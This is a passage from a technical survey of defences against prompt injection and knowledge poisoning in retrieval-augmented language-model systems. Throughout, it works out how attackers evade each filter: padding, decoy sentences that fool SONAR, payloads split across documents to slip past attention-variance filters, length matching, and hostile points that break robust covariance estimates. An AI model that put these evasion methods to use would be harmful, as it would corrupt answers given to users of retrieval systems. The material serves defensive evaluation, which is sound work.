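To find out why detection falls on longer inputs, Chen and colleagues padded inputs to the same lengths with either harmless filler or repeated copies of the harmful text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the detection rate fell from 76% to 25% with filler, but only from 85% to 68% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length. *PISanitizer* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of detecting injections in long texts to the small share of the text that the injected instruction takes up.

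The models missed harmful text more often when it was in the middle of an input than at its ends, and the injections of Liu and colleagues also worked well in the middle. However, filler on the same topic as the harmful text made detection slightly easier than random filler did, and padding in a retrieved document usually has to be on topic so that the document still matches the query.

These effects are small for the passages in the batch of ten. Padding a document to 250 tokens gets it past the density score but hardly affects a detector that handles 256 words well. The loss becomes serious when a system retrieves whole reports or long web pages.

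### Scoring smaller pieces

Padding works because the rule averages over the whole document. A defender can instead divide each document into chunks and score them separately, so that text added in other chunks no longer dilutes the instruction.

Suppose each chunk has 50 tokens. One listed word then gives a chunk a density of 2 per 100 tokens, so the old limit of 0.8 would flag every document that contains a listed word. A more tolerant rule flags a chunk only if it contains two listed words. To pass, the attacker has to separate the two words, which means rewriting the instruction instead of adding text after it. With fixed chunks, two neighbouring words can still fall on either side of a boundary and go unflagged. Overlapping windows prevent this, and the document's score is then the highest density found in any window.

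A longer document is more likely to cause a false alarm because it has more chunks, each of which could be wrongly flagged. If legitimate text contains one listed word per 1,000 tokens, scattered at random, the two-word rule flags 0.4% of 150-token passages, 2.4% of 1,000-token documents and 21.5% of 10,000-token documents.

Chen and colleagues measured the same effect in six of their models. They split each input into chunks and treated the whole input as unsafe if the model flagged any chunk. The table shows how often this method flagged a safe input.

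| Input length in words | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Ordinary documents would probably do worse, because Chen and colleagues had already removed any filler passage that one of their screening models marked unsafe. Chunking still helped on long inputs. Using 256-word chunks raised the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 40 to 78 out of 100 on 32,768-word inputs, but chunking brought no gain on 256-word inputs. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off with injection detectors, where smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance.

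A population-relative score can reduce these false alarms by comparing a long document's worst window with the worst windows of other long documents. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, reports a similar change to kNNGuard, a detector that compares a text with stored examples. Matching the examples to the text's length, and pooling several windows instead of using one summary of the whole text, raised its AUC on long harmful content from 0.55 to 0.83.

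The defender should still give each document one score, that of its worst window, instead of pooling all the windows from a batch into one population. With pooling, the contamination fraction would be the attacker's share of the text rather than of the documents, so padding would increase it. In the batch of ten, one attacker document of 1,000 characters holds 18% of the text, three hold 46% and four hold 57%, so the attacker would control the median with four documents instead of five.

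### SONAR: comparing sentences within a text

SONAR works sentence by sentence and measures meaning instead of counting words. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) built it on natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The model only outputs probabilities, so an injection can't make it carry out a task.

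Let $I$ be the trusted instruction, such as "summarise this document", and $S_i$ a sentence of the retrieved text. With $p_e$ for the probability of entailment and $p_c$ for that of contradiction, SONAR computes

$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I)$$

A factual sentence neither follows from the instruction nor conflicts with it, so both values are near zero. A sentence that tries to replace the instruction should have a low $a_i$ and a high $c_i$. SONAR then proceeds as follows:

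1. It converts both values into ordinary z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation over the sentences of the same text, and adds them: $q_i = Z(c_i) + Z(-a_i)$.
2. It marks a sentence as a "seed" if $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the $q$ values. If no sentence qualifies, it marks the one with the highest score. It also marks any sentence that the model rates at least 50% likely to be a command.
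3. It adds neighbouring sentences whose $a_i$ is at least half a standard deviation below the mean, and removes the whole span from the first marked sentence to the last.
4. It removes other nearby sentences that strong entailment links connect to a seed, and joins up what is left.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B with SONAR in place, using 208 test prompts for each type of attack.

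| Test | Plain instruction | Override | Fake completion | Completion and override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full SONAR | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seeds only, no removal of neighbours | 2.9% | 25.5% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Adaptive: optimised suffix | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Adaptive: interleaved text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive: repeated instruction | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

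These are strong results, and SONAR also did better on harder material. In the code task of BIPIA, another collection of injection tests, 15.0% of attacks succeeded against SONAR, compared with 36.5% against the next best defence.

The z-score cut-off probably contributed little to SONAR's results. The texts were very short, averaging 2.2 sentences before the attack and 3.2 after a plain injection. In a three-sentence text, no z-score can reach 1.5, so the cut-off can't mark anything, and the seed must come from the command check or from the rule that always marks the highest-scoring sentence. This may also explain why changing the thresholds didn't affect the results. Datta and colleagues attribute this to the wide separation between injected and honest sentences, but SONAR marks the top sentence even if the cut-off marks nothing.

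Longer injections are harder to detect with any ordinary z-score, because the z-scores of a group of equal outliers fall as the group's share of the text grows. If all the injected sentences have the same high score and all the others have the same low score, the cut-off of 1.5 misses the injected sentences once they exceed 31% of the text. In the override tests, they made up about 58%. Under the same assumption, the looser cut-off for neighbours catches injected sentences until they reach 80% of the text, which is consistent with the large drop in attack success when SONAR removes neighbours as well as seeds.

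On clean inputs, always removing a sentence lowered the share of responses that carried out the user's task by an average of 4.3 percentage points across five models. That measure deliberately leaves out whether the answer was factually correct, which matters in a retrieval system because the deleted sentence may be the one that contains the answer.

### When the attacker writes the whole document

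Datta and colleagues assume that the injection sits inside otherwise honest text, such as a hostile comment on a genuine web page. But an attacker who publishes the page writes every sentence. If SONAR processes each document separately, that attacker controls all the text used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

Suppose a ten-sentence page has one payload sentence with a contradiction score of 0.60 and nine ordinary sentences that each score 0.02. The payload's z-score is 3.0. If the attacker replaces two of the ordinary sentences with harmless decoys that each score 0.95, the mean rises from 0.08 to 0.26 and the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.38. The payload's z-score falls to 0.9, while each decoy's is 1.8. If the other signal behaves the same way, SONAR marks the decoys and not the payload.

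SONAR would still remove the payload if it stood next to either decoy or between them. The command check could also catch it, and protects the system more reliably here than the relative score does, because it uses a fixed limit that other sentences can't shift.

The adaptive tests don't settle how well these parts would hold up. The optimised suffix lowered only $c_i$, the contradiction from sentence to instruction. Datta and colleagues say it failed because it left $a_i$ and the command check alone, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. An attacker who knows the whole rule would target all three.

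Removing the whole span between marked sentences also makes swamping possible. An attacker who can add one suspicious sentence at the top of an honest page and another at the bottom could make SONAR delete nearly everything between them. Something like this may have happened in the interleaving test, where the share of responses that carried out the user's task fell to between 67% and 69%. Datta and colleagues attribute the fall to the repetitive text the attack inserts.

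Running SONAR on all ten retrieved documents as one text would bring honest sentences back into the comparison. But the attacker's influence would then depend on how large a share of the sentences they wrote, and padding increases that share.

### Spreading the payload over several documents

An attacker can also dilute a payload by splitting it across documents, without making any of them longer. Under the density limit of 0.8, a document with two listed words needs 1,000 characters. If the attacker puts each word in a separate document, each document needs only 500 characters, which fits the batch of ten without flooding to raise the length limit.

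An instruction split across several documents works only if the retriever returns every part and the model puts the parts together. If each of five necessary parts has an independent 90% chance of retrieval, all five arrive only 59% of the time. A false claim is easier to spread across documents because each one can support it separately, so the attack can survive the loss of one or two.

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested such an attack by planting five short documents for each question, each offering a different kind of support for the same wrong answer. By default, about 80% of each document was harmless, leaving some 19 to 29 words out of 120 for the misleading part. They ran the attack on 108 combinations of question set, retriever, number of retrieved documents, databases and language model.

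Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack's success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points. At this scale, a larger batch mostly gives the remaining planted documents a chance to be retrieved. The earlier finding that retrieving more documents reduces the attacker's share of the batch came from a different setting, in which Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts when only five were hostile.

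Spreading the claim across several documents also puts more planted text in the retrieved batch, and five planted documents out of ten are enough to break down the median and the MAD. The attacker may not need to distort these statistics, since 120-word paragraphs in a neutral style have ordinary lengths and few command words.

To measure how visible the attack was, Pereira and colleagues scored each sentence for signs such as stating the wrong answer, giving instructions or claiming authority. Most of the planted text counted as normal, far more than in a direct attack that states the false claim openly. The comparison favours the spread-out attack because stating the wrong answer adds the most points, and this attack is designed to do that less. A defender couldn't use this score, since it requires knowing both the correct answer and the attacker's chosen one. It is still unknown how many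 of these documents a working detector would catch.

The content of other sources mattered more than the number of documents retrieved. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points, because clean passages then competed for the same places. Poisoning the second copy as well raised it by 11.0 points, which more than cancelled the benefit.

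## Attack documents with normal feature values, and what adaptive tests measured

If a payload document has the same length and density of command words as a typical benign page, a rule that uses only those two features will miss it, however accurate the median and the MAD are. An inequality limits how well any rule based on document features can detect such attacks.

### A limit on every rule

For a given feature, let $p(x)$ be the share of honest documents with the value $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of attack documents with that value. Any rule based on the feature amounts to a set $A$ of values to flag. Adding up $q(x)$ over $A$ gives the rule's detection rate, and adding up $p(x)$ gives its false-alarm rate. The difference between the two rates satisfies

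$$\sum_{x \in A} \big(q(x) - p(x)\big) \;\le \sum_{x:\, q(x) > p(x)} \big(q(x) - p(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(p, q)$$

The left side is largest when $A$ contains exactly the values that are more common among attack documents, and it then equals the sum on the right. This sum is called the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore can't have a detection rate higher than 0.01 plus the total variation distance.

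The bound also covers scores that depend on the batch. Fixing the other nine documents fixes the set $A$. If $p$ and $q$ don't depend on those nine documents, the inequality holds for every choice of them, and therefore also on average.

Suppose honest pages and two kinds of attack page have these lengths:

| Length in tokens | Honest pages | Attack without adaptation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
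| Under 200 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 200–299 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 300–399 | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| 400–499 | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 500 or more | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Without adaptation, the two longest groups contain a larger share of the attack pages than of the honest pages, by 15 and 40 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.55. A rule that flags every page of 400 tokens or more reaches the bound. It detects 80% of attack pages and falsely flags 25% of honest ones.

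For the adaptive attack, the distance is 0.05. Only one rule flags a share of attack pages five percentage points higher than its share of honest pages, and it flags pages of 300 to 399 tokens, the most common length. A rule that flags pages of 500 tokens or more flags 10% of both attack and honest pages, so it does no better than picking pages at random.

If a service scores 100,000 documents a day and 100 of them are hostile, a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 999 legitimate documents and at most six hostile ones.

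Most rules do worse than the bound. For example, if honest page lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and attack pages have the same spread but average 10 tokens longer, the distance is 0.20. A rule that flags the longest 1% of honest pages then catches only 3.4% of attack pages.

An attacker can bring the distance to zero without calculating anything by picking a random page from the likely search results and matching its length, so that attack lengths have the same distribution as honest ones. The only remaining clue is two documents of the same length, if the copied page turns up in the same batch. Always writing 310 tokens would be riskier, because a rule could flag exactly that length. A rule based on distance from the median can't catch this pattern, since it flags values near the median last.

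### When matching is cheap

The bound doesn't tell us how hard it is for the attacker to make $q$ resemble $p$. For length, it takes almost no effort. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) report that honest passages in their tests averaged 193 characters. Passages carrying an injected instruction averaged between 150 and 197, depending on the question set, although nobody had tried to match the length. Passages from PoisonedRAG averaged about 390 on the same questions, but only because the researchers had included the text, which is about 195 characters long, twice.

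Avoiding the words on a list is almost as easy. Producing fluent text used to be harder, but attackers can now have a language model write the passage. Some older attacks added strings of odd tokens, which a perplexity filter can catch because a language model gives such text a low probability. Choudhary and colleagues tested a filter that removed the passage with the highest perplexity from each batch of ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate against Mistral 7B on one question set was 31.6% with the filter and 30.0% without it.

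*SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack designed to write fluent passages. It reports that a perplexity check caught 8.7% of these passages, and two more elaborate detectors caught 31.6% and 34.2%. Detection rates for an earlier attack ranged from 67% to 94%.

Researchers who study poisoned training data met the same problem years earlier. One common defence, data sanitization, removes unusual examples before training a classifier. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters. Two measured distance from the centre of a class, and the other three used nearest neighbours, training loss and a low-dimensional summary of the data, respectively. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class.

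Koh and colleagues made evading the filter a constraint on the attack. If the filter removes every point whose anomaly score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the attacker looks for the most damaging points among those with $s(x) < \tau$. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks did not account for the filters and failed against them.

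These attacks worked at poisoning rates far below any breakdown point. Koh and colleagues could compute the permitted region once, from clean data, and ignore the small shift that their own points caused. Updating the region during the attack added only a few percentage points of error. Koh and colleagues also placed the poisoned points close together, so each had near neighbours and scored as normal under the nearest-neighbour filter.

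The same budget hardly changed the error on one dataset, images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The two classes are easy to separate, which may be why points inside the permitted region could do little to move the boundary. A filter can therefore work against an attacker who knows it, provided that the documents or data points it lets through can't do much harm.

### Measuring a passage's influence on the answer

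For retrieved text, the equivalent would be a feature that rises whenever an attack succeeds. Choudhary and colleagues propose attention, the weights that determine how much each input token contributes to each token of the answer. They argue that a single planted passage has to outweigh nine benign ones, so the model must draw on it unusually heavily.

Their Attention-Variance Filter works as follows:

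1. The model generates an answer, and the software averages the attention weights over all layers and heads of the network. This gives a weight $A_{ij}$ from answer token $i$ to input token $j$.
2. For each passage, the software adds up the weights on its most-attended tokens. It can use the top five, the top ten or all of them. With a fixed number, padding adds nothing to the total.
3. It divides each passage's total by the sum for the batch. Ten equally influential passages would each have a share of 10%.
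4. If the variance of the shares exceeds 26.2, it removes the passage with the highest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes the attacker controls.

The software also sorts the passages by attention before it starts, because models attend more to text near the end of a prompt. The threshold is the mean variance in clean batches plus one standard deviation.

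If one of ten passages receives $s$ percent of the attention and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is $(s-10)^2/9$, which reaches the threshold of 26.2 when $s$ is 25.4. A single planted passage can therefore take a quarter of the attention before the filter acts.

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions. The attacker controls a minority of the batch. The honest passages agree on the answer, and at least two of them support it. The defender can read attention weights, either from the model itself or from an open model used in its place. The attacker aims to put a particular answer in the response.

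The assumption about agreement is hard to meet, since most questions in the standard Natural Questions collection had only one correct text in a batch of five. When a single honest passage holds the answer, it also attracts unusual attention, and the filter may remove it. At the recommended threshold, the filter removed at least one passage from 24% of clean batches on average, ranging from 9% to 36% across models and question sets. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because losing one of ten honest passages seldom changes the answer. Accuracy on clean batches fell by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points.

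Stealth is defined through a game in which an arbiter builds a clean batch and a poisoned batch for the same question and gives both to the defender in random order. The defender must say which one is poisoned. If the defender wins with probability $w$, the defender's advantage is $|w - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, and a perfectly stealthy attack would keep it at zero for every efficient defender. A defender that chose the batch with the higher attention variance won 78% of the time, counting only attacks that worked on an undefended system.

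That game is easier than filtering, because a filter in use never has a clean version of the batch to compare against. A more informative result is that the filter removed the planted passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded when there was no filter.

### What happened when the attacker adapted

For the adaptive test, Choudhary and colleagues searched automatically for passages that produced the wrong answer and kept the attention variance low. The attacker had access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages in the batch. The table shows success rates when one passage in ten was planted, and its last column gives the better result from two search methods.

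| Model and questions | Original attack, no filter | Original attack, filter | Adaptive attack, filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, recent news, multiple choice | 27.6% | 12.6% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B, recent news | 17.2% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, recent news, multiple choice | 30.0% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B, recent news | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25% |
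| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 9.2% | 4.0% | 35% |

In five of the six rows, the adaptive attack succeeded more often against the filter than the original attack did without it. The comparison is unfair to the filter because the 20 questions in the last column were chosen mainly from those on which an earlier attack had already worked, while the first two columns cover 100 questions each. The filter still stopped most attacks on these 20 questions. The sample is also small enough that seven successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

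The search took up to five hours per question on a single high-end processor, and Choudhary and colleagues regard such attacks as an extreme case rather than a practical threat. Five hours per question is a lot for an attacker targeting thousands of questions, but not for one who wants to change the answer to a single valuable question.

An attacker with more than one document has a cheaper option, because the filter measures how unevenly attention falls on individual passages. If $m$ of ten passages are hostile and each has a share of $10 + d$ percent, with the rest divided equally, the variance is $d^2 m/(10-m)$. Setting this to 26.2 gives the largest shares that escape:

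| Hostile passages in ten | Largest share for each | Combined share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 40% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 53% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 65% |

An attacker with three passages can get more than half of the attention without triggering the filter, even though the filter's assumption of an honest majority holds.

An outside test fits this calculation. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a false claim between two documents, neither of which states it. With two planted documents in a batch of ten, the attack succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions queries despite the filter, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. The attacker had no access to the model's internals, although part of the search responded to the filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a more even spread of attention.

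The filter's setting may also have contributed. If the operator assumes one hostile passage in ten, the filter removes at most one. In either case, attention is less closely tied to success than it first appears, because the influence an attack needs over the answer can be spread across several documents.

### One short document against five defences

*DenialRAG* tests the opposite case, in which the attacker has one document of at most 100 words in a batch of five. The document supports a wrong answer and disputes the right one. A hundred words is about 600 characters, which is under the 663 that the length rule allowed a lone attacker document in the earlier batch of ten.

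Each row of the table averages 18 published success rates, one for each combination of the three tested question collections and six models.

| Defence | What it does | Compares documents with each other? | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 76% | 48–94% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before retrieval | No | 67% | 37–95% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of the documents | No | 47% | 18–92% |
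| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the documents with its own knowledge | Only through the model's reading | 47% | 8–86% |
| TrustRAG | Groups documents by similarity and drops those that conflict with other evidence or the model's knowledge | Yes | 44% | 24–73% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of documents and combines the answers | Compares answers, not documents | 18% | 3–42% |

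Of the five defences, TrustRAG is the closest to a population-relative score. On average, the attack still succeeded against it more than half as often as it did without a defence. RobustRAG, which doesn't try to identify the hostile document, did best.

Adding honest documents did little to protect the two models tested with larger batches. As the batch grew from five documents to 20, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 89% to 93% for Mistral 7B and fell from 88% to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack stayed this effective even though the larger batch cut the contamination fraction from 20% to 5%, which makes the median and the MAD more reliable.

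Attacks succeeded less often against newer models. Without a defence, the average success rate was 84% against four cheaper models and 53% against four more advanced ones. The rate against GPT-5.5, one of the advanced models, was 40%.

These figures don't measure adaptive attacks, because the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. They may also overstate the harm. *DenialRAG* counts an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appears in the response, even if the model rejects it.

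*Prevented is Not Protected* shows that a defence's measured benefit can depend on whether a test counts every response that contains the wrong answer or only those that endorse it. In 100 HotpotQA questions with one PoisonedRAG passage each, the wrong answer appeared in 60 responses without a defence and in 60 with a version of TrustRAG. A language model acting as judge found that 35 of the undefended responses endorsed the wrong answer, compared with 11 of the defended ones, a reduction of about two-thirds. The judge was uncertain about roughly ten responses in each group.

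### What a fair adaptive test requires

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported rates near zero.

The attacker in an adaptive test should have the complete rule, including its word lists, thresholds and handling of a zero median absolute deviation (MAD), and must target every part of it. SONAR's optimised attack targeted only one of its three checks, and RAGDefender's adaptive attackers used no harmless decoys, so neither test covered the attacker's most obvious next step.

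Researchers should confirm that the attack documents evade the rule. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test program that, before reporting any success rate, scores every attack document with the defender's own code and stops unless all of them fall below the threshold. Without this check, researchers can mistake a failed evasion attempt for a strong defence.

Evaluations should report the document budget with every result, as the number of hostile documents and the batch size. They should ideally test several budgets, because a detector that fails at one budget can look almost perfect at another. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, two detectors based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when the attacker had one passage in a batch of five. When the attacker had five passages, they caught none of 96.

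Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if ordinary hardware can beat it in a day, so a test can fairly let the attacker search for five hours.

An attack works only if the same document evades the filter and produces the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of an attacker's documents evade the filter and 50% produce the wrong answer when nothing filters them. The share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If most of the documents that evade the filter are ones that don't produce the wrong answer, the threat can be small even though both rates are high. The test should therefore run the whole system and count how often attack documents pass the filter and produce the wrong answer.

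Detection rates should also be reported with false-alarm rates, since a rule that flags everything detects every attack. The total variation bound concerns the difference between the two rates. It is good practice to fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *Prevented is Not Protected* does this by setting thresholds for a 1% rate on 500 clean queries. It also runs each question with clean and poisoned documents, and with the defence on and off, which exposes errors that the defence itself causes. The runs without an attack give a baseline for the scoring method. In these, the attacker's chosen answer still appeared in 17 of 100 HotpotQA responses.

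A control helps to show whether adaptation made an attack more successful. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which an attack designed to evade one layer of a defence raised the number of poisoned queries that the system failed to refuse from 5 to 17 out of 213. A control version, designed to evade a layer that the researchers had switched off, raised the number to 18. Under a decision rule fixed before the run, the researchers did not attribute the increase to the evasion technique.

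## Scoring many features at once

An attacker can easily match an honest page's length and command-word density, but matching fifty features at once is harder. In principle, measuring more features never lowers the best detection a defender can achieve, because each added feature either increases the total variation distance between the feature distributions of honest and attack documents or leaves it unchanged.

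Scoring many features at once hardly raises the ceiling for a false claim such as the museum page with the wrong weekday. It may raise the ceiling a lot for other attacks, but the defender still needs a rule for combining the features and has only the ten documents in the batch to estimate what is normal.

### Flagging on any one feature

The simplest rule flags a document if any of its robust z-scores passes the threshold, as llmshieldr does with its two scores. False alarms then add up. At a threshold of 2.5, a single feature flags 1.24% of honest documents in a large normal sample. If the $p$ features are independent, the rule flags a share of

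$$1 - (1 - 0.0124)^p$$

| Features | Honest documents flagged | Batches of ten with a false alarm | Threshold that keeps the rate at 1.24% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.2% | 12% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 22% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 46% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 12% | 71% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 46% | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| 768 | 99.99% | 100% | 4.3 |

Correlated features cause fewer false alarms, since they tend to flag the same documents, while small batches cause more.

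Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms but lets the attacker deviate further on every feature. With ten features, and honest pages that average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 20, the length limit rises from 350 to 365 tokens, which is a modest concession for nine more checks. But flooding takes no more decoys than before, because one decoy can be unusual in all ten features and raise all ten limits.

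### Mahalanobis distance

Separate checks also miss documents whose features are normal individually but unusual in combination. Suppose the pages in a collection of manuals average 300 tokens and four command words per 100 tokens, with standard deviations of 40 and 1. Long pages contain step-by-step instructions and short ones contain descriptions, so length and command-word density have a correlation of 0.8. A payload document with 240 tokens and a density of 5.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each feature. Commonly used thresholds would not flag either value, but hardly any legitimate page is both that short and that full of commands.

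The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. For a document with feature values $x$, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the honest documents and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two features with correlation $\rho$, and with $a$ and $b$ as the document's ordinary z-scores, this becomes

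$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The payload document has $a = -1.5$ and $b = 1.5$, which gives a distance of 4.7. A page of 360 tokens with the same density has a distance of 1.6, because long pages usually have many command words. The usual cutoff for two features is 2.72. In a large normal sample, it flags 2.5% of benign documents, about as many as checking each feature separately with a cutoff of 2.5.

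A 240-token page can contain up to 15 command words and still pass both separate checks, but it exceeds the Mahalanobis cutoff if it has more than nine. At 360 tokens, the limit is 23 under both rules. An attacker who knows the Mahalanobis rule can therefore avoid its stricter limit by writing the longer page.

### Estimating the covariance when some documents are hostile

The formula needs a centre and a covariance matrix, and planted documents can distort both, so masking can occur with two features as well. If documents like the 240-token payload make up 20% of a large collection, they shift the ordinary mean and covariance so far that the payload's distance falls from 4.7 to 1.8.

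*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows the effect on 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines, but distances based on a robust estimate make seven stand out clearly.

Their estimate, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), relies on the tightest group of documents in the batch:

1. Choose a number $h$, at least half of the $n$ documents.
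2. Among all groups of $h$ documents, find the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud that the documents form.
3. Use that group's mean as the centre and its covariance, multiplied by a correction factor, as $\Sigma$.
4. Usually, recompute both from all documents within the cutoff, which makes the estimate more precise.

Trying every group is impractical for large collections, so programs start from random groups and improve them. At each step, the program computes the group's mean and covariance, then replaces the group with the $h$ documents closest to that mean, which never increases the determinant. For a batch of ten documents with two features, a program can try every group, since $h$ is 6 and there are only 210 groups.

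Small batches may have too few documents for scoring several features at once. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five documents per feature, so two features call for at least eleven. They also warn that the usual cutoff often flags too many observations, and that a cutoff from a different distribution works better for small samples.

### Fewer hostile documents are enough

The MCD is affine equivariant, which means that it follows any rescaling or mixing of the features. The resulting distances stay the same if the operator counts characters instead of tokens, or replaces two features with their sum and difference. This property has a price. When no more than $p$ honest documents lie on a common line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent (a hyperplane), the breakdown point of an affine-equivariant covariance estimate is at most

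$$\frac{\lfloor (n - p + 1)/2 \rfloor}{n}$$

| Features | Hostile documents that break the best estimate, batch of 10 | Same, pool of 50 | Fewest documents Hubert and colleagues recommend |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 23 | 26 |
| 9 | 1 | 21 | 46 |
| 20 | – | 15 | 101 |

The MCD reaches this bound with a suitable $h$, so the bound can't be lowered. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* points out that the corresponding limit for the centre alone is less certain. This matters little here because a Mahalanobis distance also needs the covariance.

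An example with two features, length and density, shows where the loss comes from. An attacker who controls four of ten documents can place all four on the straight line through any two honest pages, so that six documents lie on it. Those six span no area, so their covariance determinant is zero, the minimum possible, and the MCD selects them. The other four honest pages lie off the line, and their distances become infinite. If the program deletes those pages, the attacker's share rises from 40% to 67%. With a separate median and MAD for each feature, four documents out of ten can't break either estimate.

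With nine features, the score becomes meaningless even without an attack. The MCD has to use all ten documents, so it reduces to the ordinary mean and covariance. Each document then has a distance of exactly $9/\sqrt{10}$, or about 2.85, whatever it contains, as long as the ten don't all lie on one hyperplane. The same thing happened in a batch of two with one feature, where both documents scored 0.6745.

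Tied values can make the determinant zero before the attacker adds anything. If eight of ten pages contain no command words, for example, those eight already lie on the line where density is zero. Hubert and colleagues describe a regularised MCD that keeps the matrix invertible even with more features than documents. Like the fixed minimum spread for a zero MAD, it prevents division by zero by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the batch.

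### Robust means in high dimensions

Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and computer scientists have developed estimators for data of this kind since about 2016. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, analyse them under the strong contamination model:

1. The algorithm asks for $n$ samples, and nature draws them from an unknown distribution.
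2. The attacker inspects all of them, removes up to $\varepsilon n$ and puts any points at all in their place.
3. The algorithm sees only the altered set and has to estimate the mean of the original distribution.

This describes retrieval fairly well, though it is somewhat pessimistic, because in practice the retriever decides which honest pages drop out.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately works poorly here. If 10% of the values in one coordinate are hostile, its median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations. That error is harmless alone, but an attacker can cause it in all 768 coordinates of an embedding, for a total distance of $0.14 \times \sqrt{768}$, or 3.9. With a hostile fraction $\varepsilon$ and $p$ coordinates, the error can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can be equally far off if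 all the hostile points lie in the same direction.

Removing distant points first doesn't stop an attacker from shifting the mean. In 768 dimensions, a typical legitimate point is about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28, standard deviations from the mean, so the attacker can place points at that distance without any of them being unusually far away. If 10% of the points are at that distance in the same direction, they move the ordinary mean by about 2.8 standard deviations.

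The spectral filter looks for hostile points that pull together. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction. Those points must lie an average of $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in that direction, so they add at least

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance there. When ε is 0.1, moving the mean by half a standard deviation adds 2.5 to a variance that should be about 1. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.1, which is hard to see but also does little damage. The filter uses this relationship as follows:

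1. Compute the mean and covariance of all the points.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean in that direction, and remove the most extreme ones. The cut-off comes from how many honest points should lie that far out.
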